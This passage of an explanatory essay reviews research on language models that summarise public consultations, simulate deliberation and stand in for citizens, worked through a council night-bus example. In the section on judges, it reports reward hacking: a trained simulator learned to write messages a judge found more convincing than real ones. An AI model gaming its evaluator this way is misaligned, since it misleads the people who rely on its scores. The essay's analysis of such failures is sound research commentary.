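To look for such a gap, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries reflected the views of these self-described minorities less well than everyone else's. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also checked all ten original questions, treating the opinions furthest in meaning from the rest as minority views. The gap averaged 0.036 on these questions, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups.

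On the five-point scale people used, 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point and 0.08 is about 0.6. The typical shortfall is therefore small, although an average could include a few opinions the summary left out completely.

The trained judge supplied all of these scores and may have caused part of the gap. If it gives low marks for how well a summary represents unusual opinions, whatever the summary says, every model will appear to neglect minorities. An opinion unlike the others may also be off topic, in which case a good summary should omit it. Asking people with minority views to rate the summaries would give a more reliable figure.

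The paper's detailed test doesn't support another warning in its abstract, that the order of the comments biases summaries. For GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model, with 500 or 1,000 comments, an opinion's place in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary reflected it.

### Who drops out of a parliamentary summary

Order did matter in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006.

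Common quality measures compare the whole summary with the whole source, so they can miss serious errors. In the researchers' toy example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions scores 0.72 on one such measure, while an accurate paraphrase scores 0.62.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model read only the summary and write down what each speaker had said. They compared each reconstruction with the speaker's real speech, and a speaker whom the summary left out scored 0. The swapped summary's score fell to 0.50, while the paraphrase scored 0.56. Three people checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

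The table shows scores for speakers at different points in a debate, calculated from curves the researchers fitted to their results. "In one step" means the model summarised the whole debate at once. "In stages" means it summarised each speech under the headings of issues, positions, arguments and proposals, combined the speeches under each heading, and then wrote the final summary.

| Model and method | Start | Middle | End |
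|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, in one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Working in stages made the scores more even, though for Claude and GPT-5 this was partly because the earliest speakers' scores fell. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't reduce the bias, and it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall.

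The staged method didn't remove other gaps. The Claude models and Phi-4 represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties. For Claude, this was mainly because the summaries left out more of what other parties' speakers said. Phi-4's gap showed only with the staged method, because its one-step summaries dropped so many speakers from every party.

Scores were also lower for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the model worked from official English translations. Some of this gap may be measurement error, since the software that compared the texts also handles those languages less well.

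The two studies probably disagree about order because they counted different things. In the study of public comments, a summary could reflect someone's opinion even if it took that opinion from another person's comment. If thirty people make the same point, it still reaches the summary even when the model neglects the middle of the list. In the other study, a member of parliament scored well only if the summary attributed the right points to that member. Order is therefore most likely to affect a view that appears only once, and losing that view would barely change an average over hundreds of comments. An official can check for this by summarising the file several times in different orders and looking for points that appear in some summaries but not others.

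### Settling the content before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the merging from the writing altogether. They tested their method on critics' reviews of 914 films, with about 94 reviews per film:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing.
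2. A formula merges the critics' records into one verdict on each aspect.
3. A model turns each verdict into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence."
4. A model joins the sentences into a paragraph.

The formula scores a positive opinion as 1 and a negative one as 0. It considers every possible set of verdicts and picks the one with the lowest

total disagreement = sum of |verdict − critic's score| over all critics and aspects

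Suppose 88 critics like the performances and 12 don't. A positive verdict would contradict 12 critics and a negative one 88, so the formula gives "positive". Each aspect adds to the total separately, so with yes-or-no scores the formula gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect, except in a tie. Aghaebe and colleagues nevertheless present it as an alternative to majority voting.

The model that writes the summary receives only the verdicts, so it can report that critics liked the performances and disliked the plot, but not that they disagreed about the performances.

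GPT-4.1 rated how clearly the summaries showed disagreement on a ten-point scale. Using the formula instead of having the model merge the reviews as it wrote raised the score of Llama 8B, a small model, from 3.3 to 6.8 but lowered GPT-5's from 6.7 to 5.1. Part of Llama's gain came from fixing a more basic failure, since without the formula it had produced instructions for writing code instead of a summary for one film. GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose judge, and ratings from such judges matched people's only weakly in the study of public comments.

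The useful idea is to decide what the summary will report before anyone writes it. An official can do that without the formula by reporting the counts instead of the verdicts.

### A hundred statements, twelve of them dissenting

Suppose the council offers a compromise in which the night bus runs until one in the morning and vans take over after that. It asks 100 randomly chosen riders what they think, and a model correctly records each rider's position and main reason:

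| Position | Main reason | Riders |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The vans would mean a shorter wait | 52 |
| Accept | The bus would still run until one | 36 |
| Reject | The vans cost more | 5 |
| Reject | Their shifts overrun, so they would miss a booked van | 4 |
| Reject | They don't trust the council to keep the bus | 3 |

A model that receives the 100 statements and a request for a summary might write:

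> Riders broadly welcome the compromise, especially the shorter waits. Some raised concerns about cost, reliability and trust.

Nothing in this summary is false, but "some" could mean 5 riders or 45. The summary describes a general welcome and leaves out that 36 riders accept because the bus would still run until one o'clock. It also uses the vague word "reliability" where the concern is that four people could be stranded in the middle of the night. The film-review formula would lose even more, since it would return only "accept".

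Here is a summary built from the counts:

> Of 100 riders, 88 accept the compromise, 36 of them mainly because the bus would still run until one. Twelve reject it. Five say the vans cost too much, and three don't trust the council to keep the bus. Four say their shifts overrun without warning, so they would miss a booked van and have no way home.

If each number links to the statements behind it, a councillor can check them.

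The official still has to decide how much space each view gets. In a 200-word summary, the twelve dissenters' proportional share is 24 words. The four riders whose shifts overrun get eight, enough for "Four would be stranded if their shifts overran." That leaves no room to say how often shifts overrun, or that keeping one van on standby would solve the problem. Giving the objection 60 words would make room for both, but then 30% of the summary would cover something that 4% of riders said. A councillor who skims it may conclude that the riders are deeply divided.

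Giving each view space in proportion to its support conflicts with protecting a serious objection, because readers take length as a sign of both how many people hold a view and how much it matters. Starting with the number of people behind each view helps, because readers no longer have to judge support from length. The official writing the account can then give extra space to any objection that would mean serious or lasting harm if true, however few people raised it.

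Deciding which objections qualify is a value judgment that somebody has to make. The council should set the rule before anyone reads the statements, and the official should check the facts behind each objection, because any small group has a reason to describe its complaint as an emergency. The four riders in the sample also represent roughly 40 of the bus's 1,000 riders.

### When simulated people discuss the question

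A summary reports what people think now, but people may change their minds when they hear from one another. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether models can simulate such changes.

They first asked 640 simulated Koreans eight two-option policy questions based on national surveys. The personas' answers differed from the public's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on which of six models produced them. For example, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real people. Where real demographic groups differed, these personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

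The personas then discussed a survey question in groups of six, with three on each side, for three rounds. Each persona answered the question privately after every round. The results looked like deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and the even split turned into a clear majority on six of the seven questions. The personas also responded to one another's points more as the discussion went on.

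To test whether the discussion had caused the changes, Jang and colleagues reran the same groups as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows, for four of the questions, the average number of GPT-6-sol's six agents that ended up on the first side. Every group started with three agents on that side.

| Question | After discussion | After monologues |
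|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth first? | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment? | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families? | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing for families? | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, discussion and monologue differed by less than half an agent per group on average, even allowing for chance. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the average difference may have been as large as 0.7 agents.

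The other agents had some influence. Averages can hide groups that moved in opposite directions, and GPT-6-sol's individual groups differed by 0.32 agents more than repeated monologues did. Most of that extra difference came from the question about penalties, where the personas had been most divided. But a one-line reminder of an agent's starting position had a much larger effect. It cut the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides from about half to 1% or less.

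This was not visible in the transcripts. Two models from other companies rated the discussions, and groups where nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups where many members did.

The researchers also compared the agents with a real event. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the arguments and 59.2% after a three-day session. Meanwhile, the share who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%.

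Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' records, chosen to match the panel. Initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across models. In all six models, most agents ended up against resuming, whether they had discussed the question or only talked to themselves. The exercise was thinner than the real one, which had experts and moderators. Each agent had only five facts about its person and short summaries of both sides' arguments.

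The agents also discounted what others said. When an argument against their position came from another participant, 18% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. The share rose to 34% when the same argument was labeled as an expert's, 75% when it had no source, and 93% when it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn.

Agents influence one another more in some settings. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the starting answers of people in 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups reached full agreement 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

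When the agents couldn't see one another's messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, so discussion mattered a great deal there. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, probably because the agents could solve the puzzle on their own. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still nearly always agreed, but in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

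Simulated groups don't always agree more than real ones. Shao studied a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, with only five groups, and found that the agents held on to their starting opinions more than the students did. An official therefore can't correct a simulated meeting by assuming that real riders would agree somewhat less.

Anyone who claims that a simulated group deliberates should at least rerun the simulation with the agents' messages hidden from one another, because a lively transcript in which agents change their minds is not enough evidence. If both runs reach the same result, the discussion probably didn't produce it. If the results differ, the agents influenced one another, but only a comparison with a real group can show whether people would respond the same way.

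If six simulated riders discuss the night bus and five end up favouring the vans, the council still can't reliably tell whether real riders would change their minds. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments instead, much as Fulay and Roy's campus tool did, but Jang's team had no record of real people's arguments to test this against.

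## Training a model to represent people faithfully

Nobody had trained the model that simulated the riders in that discussion for the task, and better prompts fix only some of its faults. Fine-tuning can change how the model interprets a rider's letter. But someone first has to define a good answer, because training pushes the model toward whatever that definition rewards, even where the definition is wrong.

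### A stand-in that leaves the outcome unchanged

Suppose four riders are due to meet the council, but one, a hospital cleaner, has to work, so a model takes the cleaner's place. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that testing whether the model says exactly what the cleaner would have said is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because the model needn't copy details that make no difference to the plan, such as the cleaner's spelling. It is too weak because a small error early on can change the rest of the meeting, and a test that checks remarks one at a time would miss that.

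The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compare outcomes instead. On their definition, a representative is faithful if putting it in the person's place leaves the participants as satisfied with the outcome, on average, as they would have been otherwise. They measure how far a representative falls short as

R(π, π′) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π, τ], E[Q(ω) | π′, τ] )

where

- π is how the real participants behave, and π′ is the same with a model standing in for one or more of them
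- τ is the decision process, such as a vote or a chaired meeting
- ω is the outcome
- Q gives each participant's score for the outcome
- E is the average over many runs, since the same meeting could go differently each time
- L measures the gap between the two sets of average scores
- max picks the largest gap across all the processes and scoring functions under consideration.

A perfect representative has an R of zero. If the cleaner would rate the plan 6 out of 7 after attending and 4 after sending the model instead, the cleaner's gap is 2 points.

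### Standing in for people who wrote critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tried this with data from British volunteers, who had discussed issues such as a wealth tax in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to write the critiques. They trained the models on 5,484 critiques from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 other people discussing other questions. The prompt contained the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what the person had written about other questions. Replacing what the person had written about other questions with demographic facts made the small model much worse at predicting what people wrote.

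When untrained models wrote the critiques, the revised statement scored clearly lower with the people the models had replaced. With the fine-tuned models, it scored about as well as the original, even when the models replaced the whole group.

One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small fine-tuned model wrote only that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the large one mentioned the worry about rich people leaving.

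These are good results on a fairly easy task. The models already had each person's opinion on the question, so they only had to work out how the person would react to a draft. The satisfaction scores came from another model, not from the participants. The researchers trained their models to imitate critiques, so the experiment doesn't show what training them directly to make R small would do.

The definition also has a weakness, because any representative of a person will pass if the process ignores that person. The mediator in this experiment tended to disregard unusual critiques. Statements made with one critique from the small untrained model fell only 13% short of the best possible score, as judged by a larger model, compared with 30% when the small model replaced everyone. In theory, the max in the formula deals with this, since the tester can include a process that gives every participant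 a veto, but the experiment used only one mediator.

A proxy can also produce the right outcome for the wrong reason. Suppose the cleaner opposes the vans because hospital shifts overrun, but the proxy gives their cost as the reason. The council keeps the bus either way, so the gap is zero. If the council offers free vans a year later, the proxy's objection no longer applies, and the cleaner is left stranded when a shift overruns. A proxy for the riders should have to match their reasons as well as the outcome.

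### Five training steps

The table lists five steps that could make a proxy more faithful. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but combining all five is a proposal.

| Step | Distortion it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pair earlier texts with what the group later said | Misportrayal and omissions | Partly tested, on individuals' critiques |
| Label who wrote each text | Misportrayal | Proposal |
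| Reward the whole spread of answers | Flattening | Tested on surveys |
| Use a judge trained on the represented people's ratings | Outsiders' ideas of a good answer | Proposal, though researchers have tested other judges |
| Reward declining when evidence is thin | Invented wishes | Proposal |

For the first step, a developer gives the model only documents from before a certain date and trains it to produce what members of the group said afterwards. A model that repeats a columnist's idea of bus riders then scores badly whenever the riders said something else. The DeepMind experiment comes closest to testing this, since it used people's earlier statements to predict their later critiques. Dated collections of public comments such as DOCKET could supply many more pairs of earlier and later statements. The developer would have to make sure the later statements weren't in the model's pretraining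 data.

The second step attaches the labels from the council's file to every training text. If models misportray groups because training text rarely identifies its author, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggested, labels should help. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) that surveys already link each answer to the group that gave it. They didn't train a second model without those links, so their results can't show how much the labels contributed. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same letters, with the labels removed for one copy, and compare how each portrays riders with what riders say about themselves.

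### Training on the whole spread of answers

The third step has the most evidence. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans, Southerners and people on low incomes. They trained models to give each answer a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match these shares, as with the log loss for the night bus.

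The next table shows the average error for the largest model, Llama-3-70B. The error reflects how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the distribution of people's answers. Neither set of questions was in the training data, and a different organisation ran the second survey.

| Method | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
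| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning cut the error by about a third on one survey and 40% on the other, but the remaining error was still around three times what chance differences between samples of people would produce. Adding five example questions with their real answers to the prompt didn't help this model.

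Suh and colleagues also trained a smaller model on only each group's most common answer. Its error on the Pew questions was 0.163, not much better than the 0.173 from prompting. Training on the full spread of answers reduced the error to 0.106.

The smaller model also improved on 23 groups that weren't in its training data. Fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between prompting and resampled human answers for these groups, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on. The gains were smallest for people of "other" races (28%) and Orthodox Christians (30%).

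This test is easier than it sounds. The new groups included 18- to 29-year-olds, many of whom would also have counted among the men, women, Democrats or Southerners in the training data. Neither the training nor the test included people who don't answer surveys.

### Learning about people in general

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied a similar method to countries, using the World Values Survey. As a check, they also put the wrong country in the prompt. If a model has learned what Kenyans think, its predictions for Kenya should get much worse when the prompt names a random other country instead.

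Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its average similarity to real answers (where 1 is a perfect match) to 0.82, from 0.61 with prompting. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.79 with the wrong country in the prompt, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from roughly half to 90%, which suggests that much of what they learned was how people anywhere tend to answer such questions.

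The training still helped with countries and questions it hadn't covered. The same model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions about countries left out of training. On new questions, it scored about 0.78, compared with roughly 0.59 from prompting. But all the models, fine-tuned or not, made countries look more alike than they are.

Suh and colleagues found better evidence that their model used the group in the prompt. Among real people, postgraduates disagree more with those who left school early than with college graduates. The fine-tuned model's answers had this pattern, even for levels of education it hadn't been trained on, while the original model's didn't.

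The council could run Cao and colleagues' check on its own proxy by asking about the drivers instead of the riders. If the answer hardly changes, the proxy may just be describing how the public usually reacts to losing a bus.

### Rewarding simulated answers

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards or penalises each one, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The obvious rule is to reward a simulated person for giving the same answer as the real one, but this causes flattening. If 60% of riders object and nothing in the prompt tells them apart, a model that always says "object" is right 60% of the time. One that says it 60% of the time is right only

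0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. The rule therefore favours giving everyone the majority's answer.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, correct for this with a second reward:

reward for an answer = share of the real group who gave it − share of the simulated group who recently gave it

Suppose 81% of riders who board at the hospital object, but 95% of the recent simulated ones did. Another "object" then earns 0.81 − 0.95 = −0.14, and "content" earns 0.19 − 0.05 = +0.14. The reward keeps pushing until the shares match. (For answers on a scale, the formula also takes account of how far apart the answers are.)

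The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Pew surveys and scored it in three ways: how often it gave a person's actual answer, how far each group's simulated spread was from the real one, and whether groups differed from the whole population in the right direction. The last score is a correlation, so higher is better. These are the results on new questions:

| Method | Correct answers | Error in spread | Group differences |
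|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the population's true spread | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the spread | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Both rewards | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The benchmark in the first row ignores who each person is, but it has the smallest error in spread. A developer looking only at that column would choose a proxy that couldn't tell a Republican from a Democrat. The model trained with both rewards was slightly worse at predicting individual answers than the model trained with one, but it was better at matching the spread and a little better at matching group differences. It beat prompting by less than two points on individual answers, so most of its benefit was on the other measures.

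The result in the third row seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, likely in part because Ma and colleagues adapted their method but changed the training examples. The new prompts gave up to 12 facts about a person, but the target was the spread of answers in one randomly chosen group that the person belonged to. The model might have to match Republicans' answers for one Southern Republican and Southerners' answers for the next, which blurs the differences between groups. In SubPOP, the prompt names only the group whose answers the model has to match. The result is a good reason to measure group differences separately, but it isn't strong evidence against SubPOP. It also comes from only one small model and one family of surveys.

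Developers can also learn from people's answers without changing the model. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, an automated search found which parts of a person's survey record helped predict what they would buy. It chose two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, along with rules for when each should count. On new people and new products, giving GPT-5.4-nano this short profile instead of the whole record raised its accuracy from 57% to 62% in one survey and from 56% to 63% when the same people answered again. Larger models with the whole record didn't clearly do better. These accuracies are still well below 85%, the rate at which people gave the same answer both times, and the study covered only one kind of decision. But anyone can read the rules and object to them, which isn't possible with a fine-tuned model's parameters.

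### Judges that a model can fool

Survey answers are easy to score, but a written account of what riders want needs a judge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model to write the next message of a particular person in a chat or on Reddit. A much larger model acted as judge. It saw the real message and the generated one, and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the person's own, with 7 meaning the generated one. From the rating s, they calculated

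reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

so anything above 5 earned nothing extra. They added this limit because in early runs the model learned to write messages that the judge found more convincing than the real ones. This is called *reward hacking*, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure.

The researchers then showed pairs of messages to 360 people, who picked the model's message as the real one 57% of the time for chats and 50% of the time for Reddit. A perfect imitation would get 50%. A higher figure means the model matched people's idea of the writer better than the writer did, which is a warning sign for anyone who wants a faithful proxy.

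A model given only a short description of the person's character passed as human about as well as one given the person's earlier messages, but its content was less like what the person actually said. Still, the training didn't make content worse overall. When given the earlier messages, the model matched people's content about as well as a version trained specifically to match it.

In the night bus example, a judge like this might reward the phrase "After twenty years on the night route" because it sounds like a driver. Hiring human raters would help only if they know the riders. If the raters are planners who believe that 90% of riders object, they will mark down an accurate account that says 60%, and successful training on their ratings would move the model closer to their mistaken belief.

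The fourth step therefore relies on ratings from the riders themselves. The council would ask riders how well a draft covers their view and what it leaves out, train a judge on their replies, and use that judge to train the proxy. None of these reinforcement-learning studies trained a model this way. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained on people's ratings of summaries did poorly on new questions, so the council would need fresh ratings for each new plan. It should also keep some riders' ratings out of training. If the judge's scores keep rising but those riders' ratings don't, the proxy is learning to score well without representing riders better, and the council should stop training.

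### Rewarding a model for declining

A model with little evidence about somebody has to fill the gap with something. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this with a simple formula:

average answer = λ × person's real view + (1 − λ) × model's default view

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the person reveals more. Suppose the cleaner's opposition to the vans is 90 out of 100 and the model's default is 50. With plenty of evidence and a λ of 0.8, the model reports 82. With one vague email and a λ of 0.1, it reports 54, close to the default.

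The error is (1 − λ) times the distance between the person and the default, so someone with unusual views needs to supply more text than a typical person to get an equally accurate proxy. Chen and colleagues assumed this formula and didn't measure it in a real model, but it explains why a model should sometimes decline to answer.

Training often teaches models to guess when they can't tell what a person would want. Ma and colleagues' accuracy reward gave 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 for a reply with no usable answer, so "I can't tell" would have scored worse than a wrong guess. That penalty is reasonable for simulating a survey in which everyone answers, but not for speaking for Ruth after her stroke.

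The fifth step would change the scores, for example to 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold.

This rule isn't enough by itself. If 90% of people want well-lit bus stops, the model can safely predict that the cleaner does too, without any evidence from the cleaner. A developer who wants a proxy for one person should also require a supporting passage. To create training examples, the developer could take records from people who have answered a question, remove every passage relevant to it, and reward the model for reporting that the evidence is missing.

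The model will probably decline most often for groups that have written least, so the council's account could leave those groups out again. Whenever the model declines, somebody should therefore ask the people concerned.

### One training example for the night bus

The council can't train a model on the current consultation, because it doesn't yet know what the riders as a whole think. It could use an earlier one. Suppose that two years ago it considered ending another late bus, the 14, at eleven o'clock. It collected letters and articles in February and surveyed 400 randomly chosen riders in April. One training example might look like this:

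| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Documents | 120 texts from February, each labelled with its author, relation to the riders, date and purpose |
| Question | Do riders of the 14 accept a last bus at eleven? |
| Spread to match | All riders: 55% reject, 35% accept, 10% unsure. Hospital stop: 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Reasons to include | Those that riders gave in April, in their own words, with the number who gave each |
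| Question to decline | Would riders pay more for a later bus? No text mentions fares |
| Ratings | 50 riders of the 14 say how well a draft covers their view and what it leaves out |

In the row of reasons, the developer should require only reasons that the documents support. Suppose three riders said in April that their depot locks its gate at eleven, but none of the February documents mention the gate. If training penalises the model for missing this reason, the model will learn to make up specific-sounding reasons because one might be right. The developer should instead record the gate as something that could be learned only by asking the riders.

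A model learns very little from one example. Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 questions, although a quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement in their smaller models. They recommend using such models to try out questions and find groups to survey more heavily, not to replace respondents. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) also rules out replacing human surveys in consequential decisions, because synthetic answers may distort minority views.

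A single council is unlikely to have hundreds of past consultations with a proper survey attached, but a transport ministry or a group of cities might. Either should leave whole routes and groups of riders out of training, to test the model on people it has never learned from. A single council would probably gain more from labelling its 200 texts and questioning 100 riders than from fine-tuning a model.

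## Testing a proxy against the people it speaks for

The council can also use its interviews with 100 randomly chosen riders to judge how far to trust its model. Suppose the model uses the council's file to predict whether each of the 1,000 riders objects to the vans, and it predicts that 84% do. The council then interviews the 100 riders, and 60 object.

The council should decide how it will judge the model before it interviews anyone, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure on which the model did well.

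### Fix the use and the tolerable error

How much error the council can tolerate depends on what it will do with the answer. If it plans to drop the vans when more than half of the riders object, the model's error is harmless, because 84% and 60% lead to the same decision. But if the council has to work out how many riders need another way home, its count will be off by 240.

Some uses of a proxy need only a rough ranking. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested simulated respondents on 22 questions that hadn't been in the previous year's survey. For most questions, the spread of simulated answers differed detectably from people's. The results supported using simulations to rank candidate questions, but not to estimate the percentages. A council with 40 possible questions and room for ten could use a model to help choose the ten, then ask real riders those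 questions.

The number of interviews limits how small an error the council can detect. With 100 riders, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. To check the model to within 3 points, the council would have to interview about 500 of the 1,000 riders, and those interviews would measure riders' views well enough that it would hardly need the model.

### Ask new questions and keep the answers away from the model

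The council should draw the 100 riders at random from everyone who uses the bus, including those who never wrote in, and ask them a question that nobody has published an answer to.

If the model has already seen the answers, or something close to them, in its training or its prompt, the test suffers from *leakage*. Published surveys are an obvious source, because pollsters put their questions and results online, where developers collect training text. Suppose the local paper once printed a survey in which 60% of the night bus riders objected to vans. A model could get full marks by repeating that figure, but the council would learn nothing about how well the model would predict riders' views on next year's fares.

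Few researchers have guarded against this. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 53 studies that compared people with language models. Only one of the 53 tested the models on new scenarios.

One safeguard is to use a survey conducted after the model was trained. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) simulated German voters in 2017 and added the 2025 election because the training data for several of its models predated the 2025 survey. Another check is to ask the model to recite the questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with 37 models and a Lithuanian workplace survey. No model recalled more than 4.7% of the questions word for word, and the models that recalled more didn't imitate people any better. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could know a survey's results without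 being able to recite its questions.

Answers can also leak through the prompt. When *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) built simulated people from one survey to predict their answers to another, it removed from their profiles every question that overlapped in meaning with a test question. The council has a similar problem if some of the 100 riders have already emailed their objections. The model can read those emails in actual use, but the council should score these riders separately in the test, because most riders haven't written anything.

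A subtler leak comes from adjusting the prompt. An official who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best fits the 100 interviews has chosen a prompt that suits those particular riders. It would be better to choose the prompt using 30 of the interviews and test it on the other 70.

### Compare the model with simple guesses

The interviews let the council compare each rider's answer with the model's prediction for that rider:

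| | Rider objects | Rider doesn't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "objects" | 52 | 32 | 84 |
| Model says "doesn't object" | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model was right about 52 + 8 = 60 riders, the same number it would have gotten right by guessing that everyone objected. Its predictions are little help in telling which riders would object, since 62% of those it expected to object did so, compared with 50% of the others.

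This is why a test needs baselines, such as the random answers and demographics-only personas in the Columbia mega-study. A conventional statistical model is also a good baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had their 37 language models answer a 68-item questionnaire as if they were real employees, and scored how well each model preserved the patterns in people's answers. The best language model scored 0.81, a conventional statistical method scored 0.82, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89.

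The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the statistical method learned from other employees' answers to the same questionnaire. The council wouldn't have those answers for a new question. But once it has interviewed 70 riders, it can fit a simple model to their answers and check whether the language model predicts the other 30 riders' answers better than the simple model does.

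### Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, and it seems harsh to blame a proxy for missing changes that nobody could predict. Researchers therefore often report a ratio, which Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, explain as the proxy's accuracy divided by the person's own accuracy at repeating their answers two weeks later:

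consistency ratio = share of answers the proxy matches ÷ share the person matches when asked again

Suppose 80% of riders give the same answer about the vans two weeks later. The model matched 60%, so its ratio is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Guessing that every rider objects also scores 75%. The council could therefore announce that its model is "75% as accurate as the riders themselves" even if the model couldn't distinguish one rider from another.

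The same thing happens with real data. The next table adds two calculations to the survey results from Park and colleagues, whose participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. The middle column is the consistency ratio. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over guessing the most common answer each method achieved.

| Method | Consistency ratio | Share of possible improvement |
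|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44% | Below zero |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 92% | 67% |

The last column shows that the demographic twin, unlike the interview twin, is nearly useless for telling people apart, even though the two look fairly similar in the middle column.

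People's own consistency isn't a true maximum either, because a proxy can exceed it. Suppose a rider answers "object" 90% of the time when asked. Two of the rider's answers will match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A proxy that always answers "object" will match the rider 90% of the time, and 90% divided by 82% is about 110%.

A high ratio has already made a weak proxy look accurate. Digital twins built from the 500-question data that Peng and colleagues later used had a ratio of about 88% on their first test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined those twins' answers in 12 experiments that each compared two versions of a question. Among people given the same version, the median correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.028.

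In one of these experiments, reframing a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Those average shifts are fairly close, but the correlation between people and their own twins was only 0.003. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' average moved in the opposite direction from people's. The council should therefore report both how close the model's average is and how well it predicts differences between riders.

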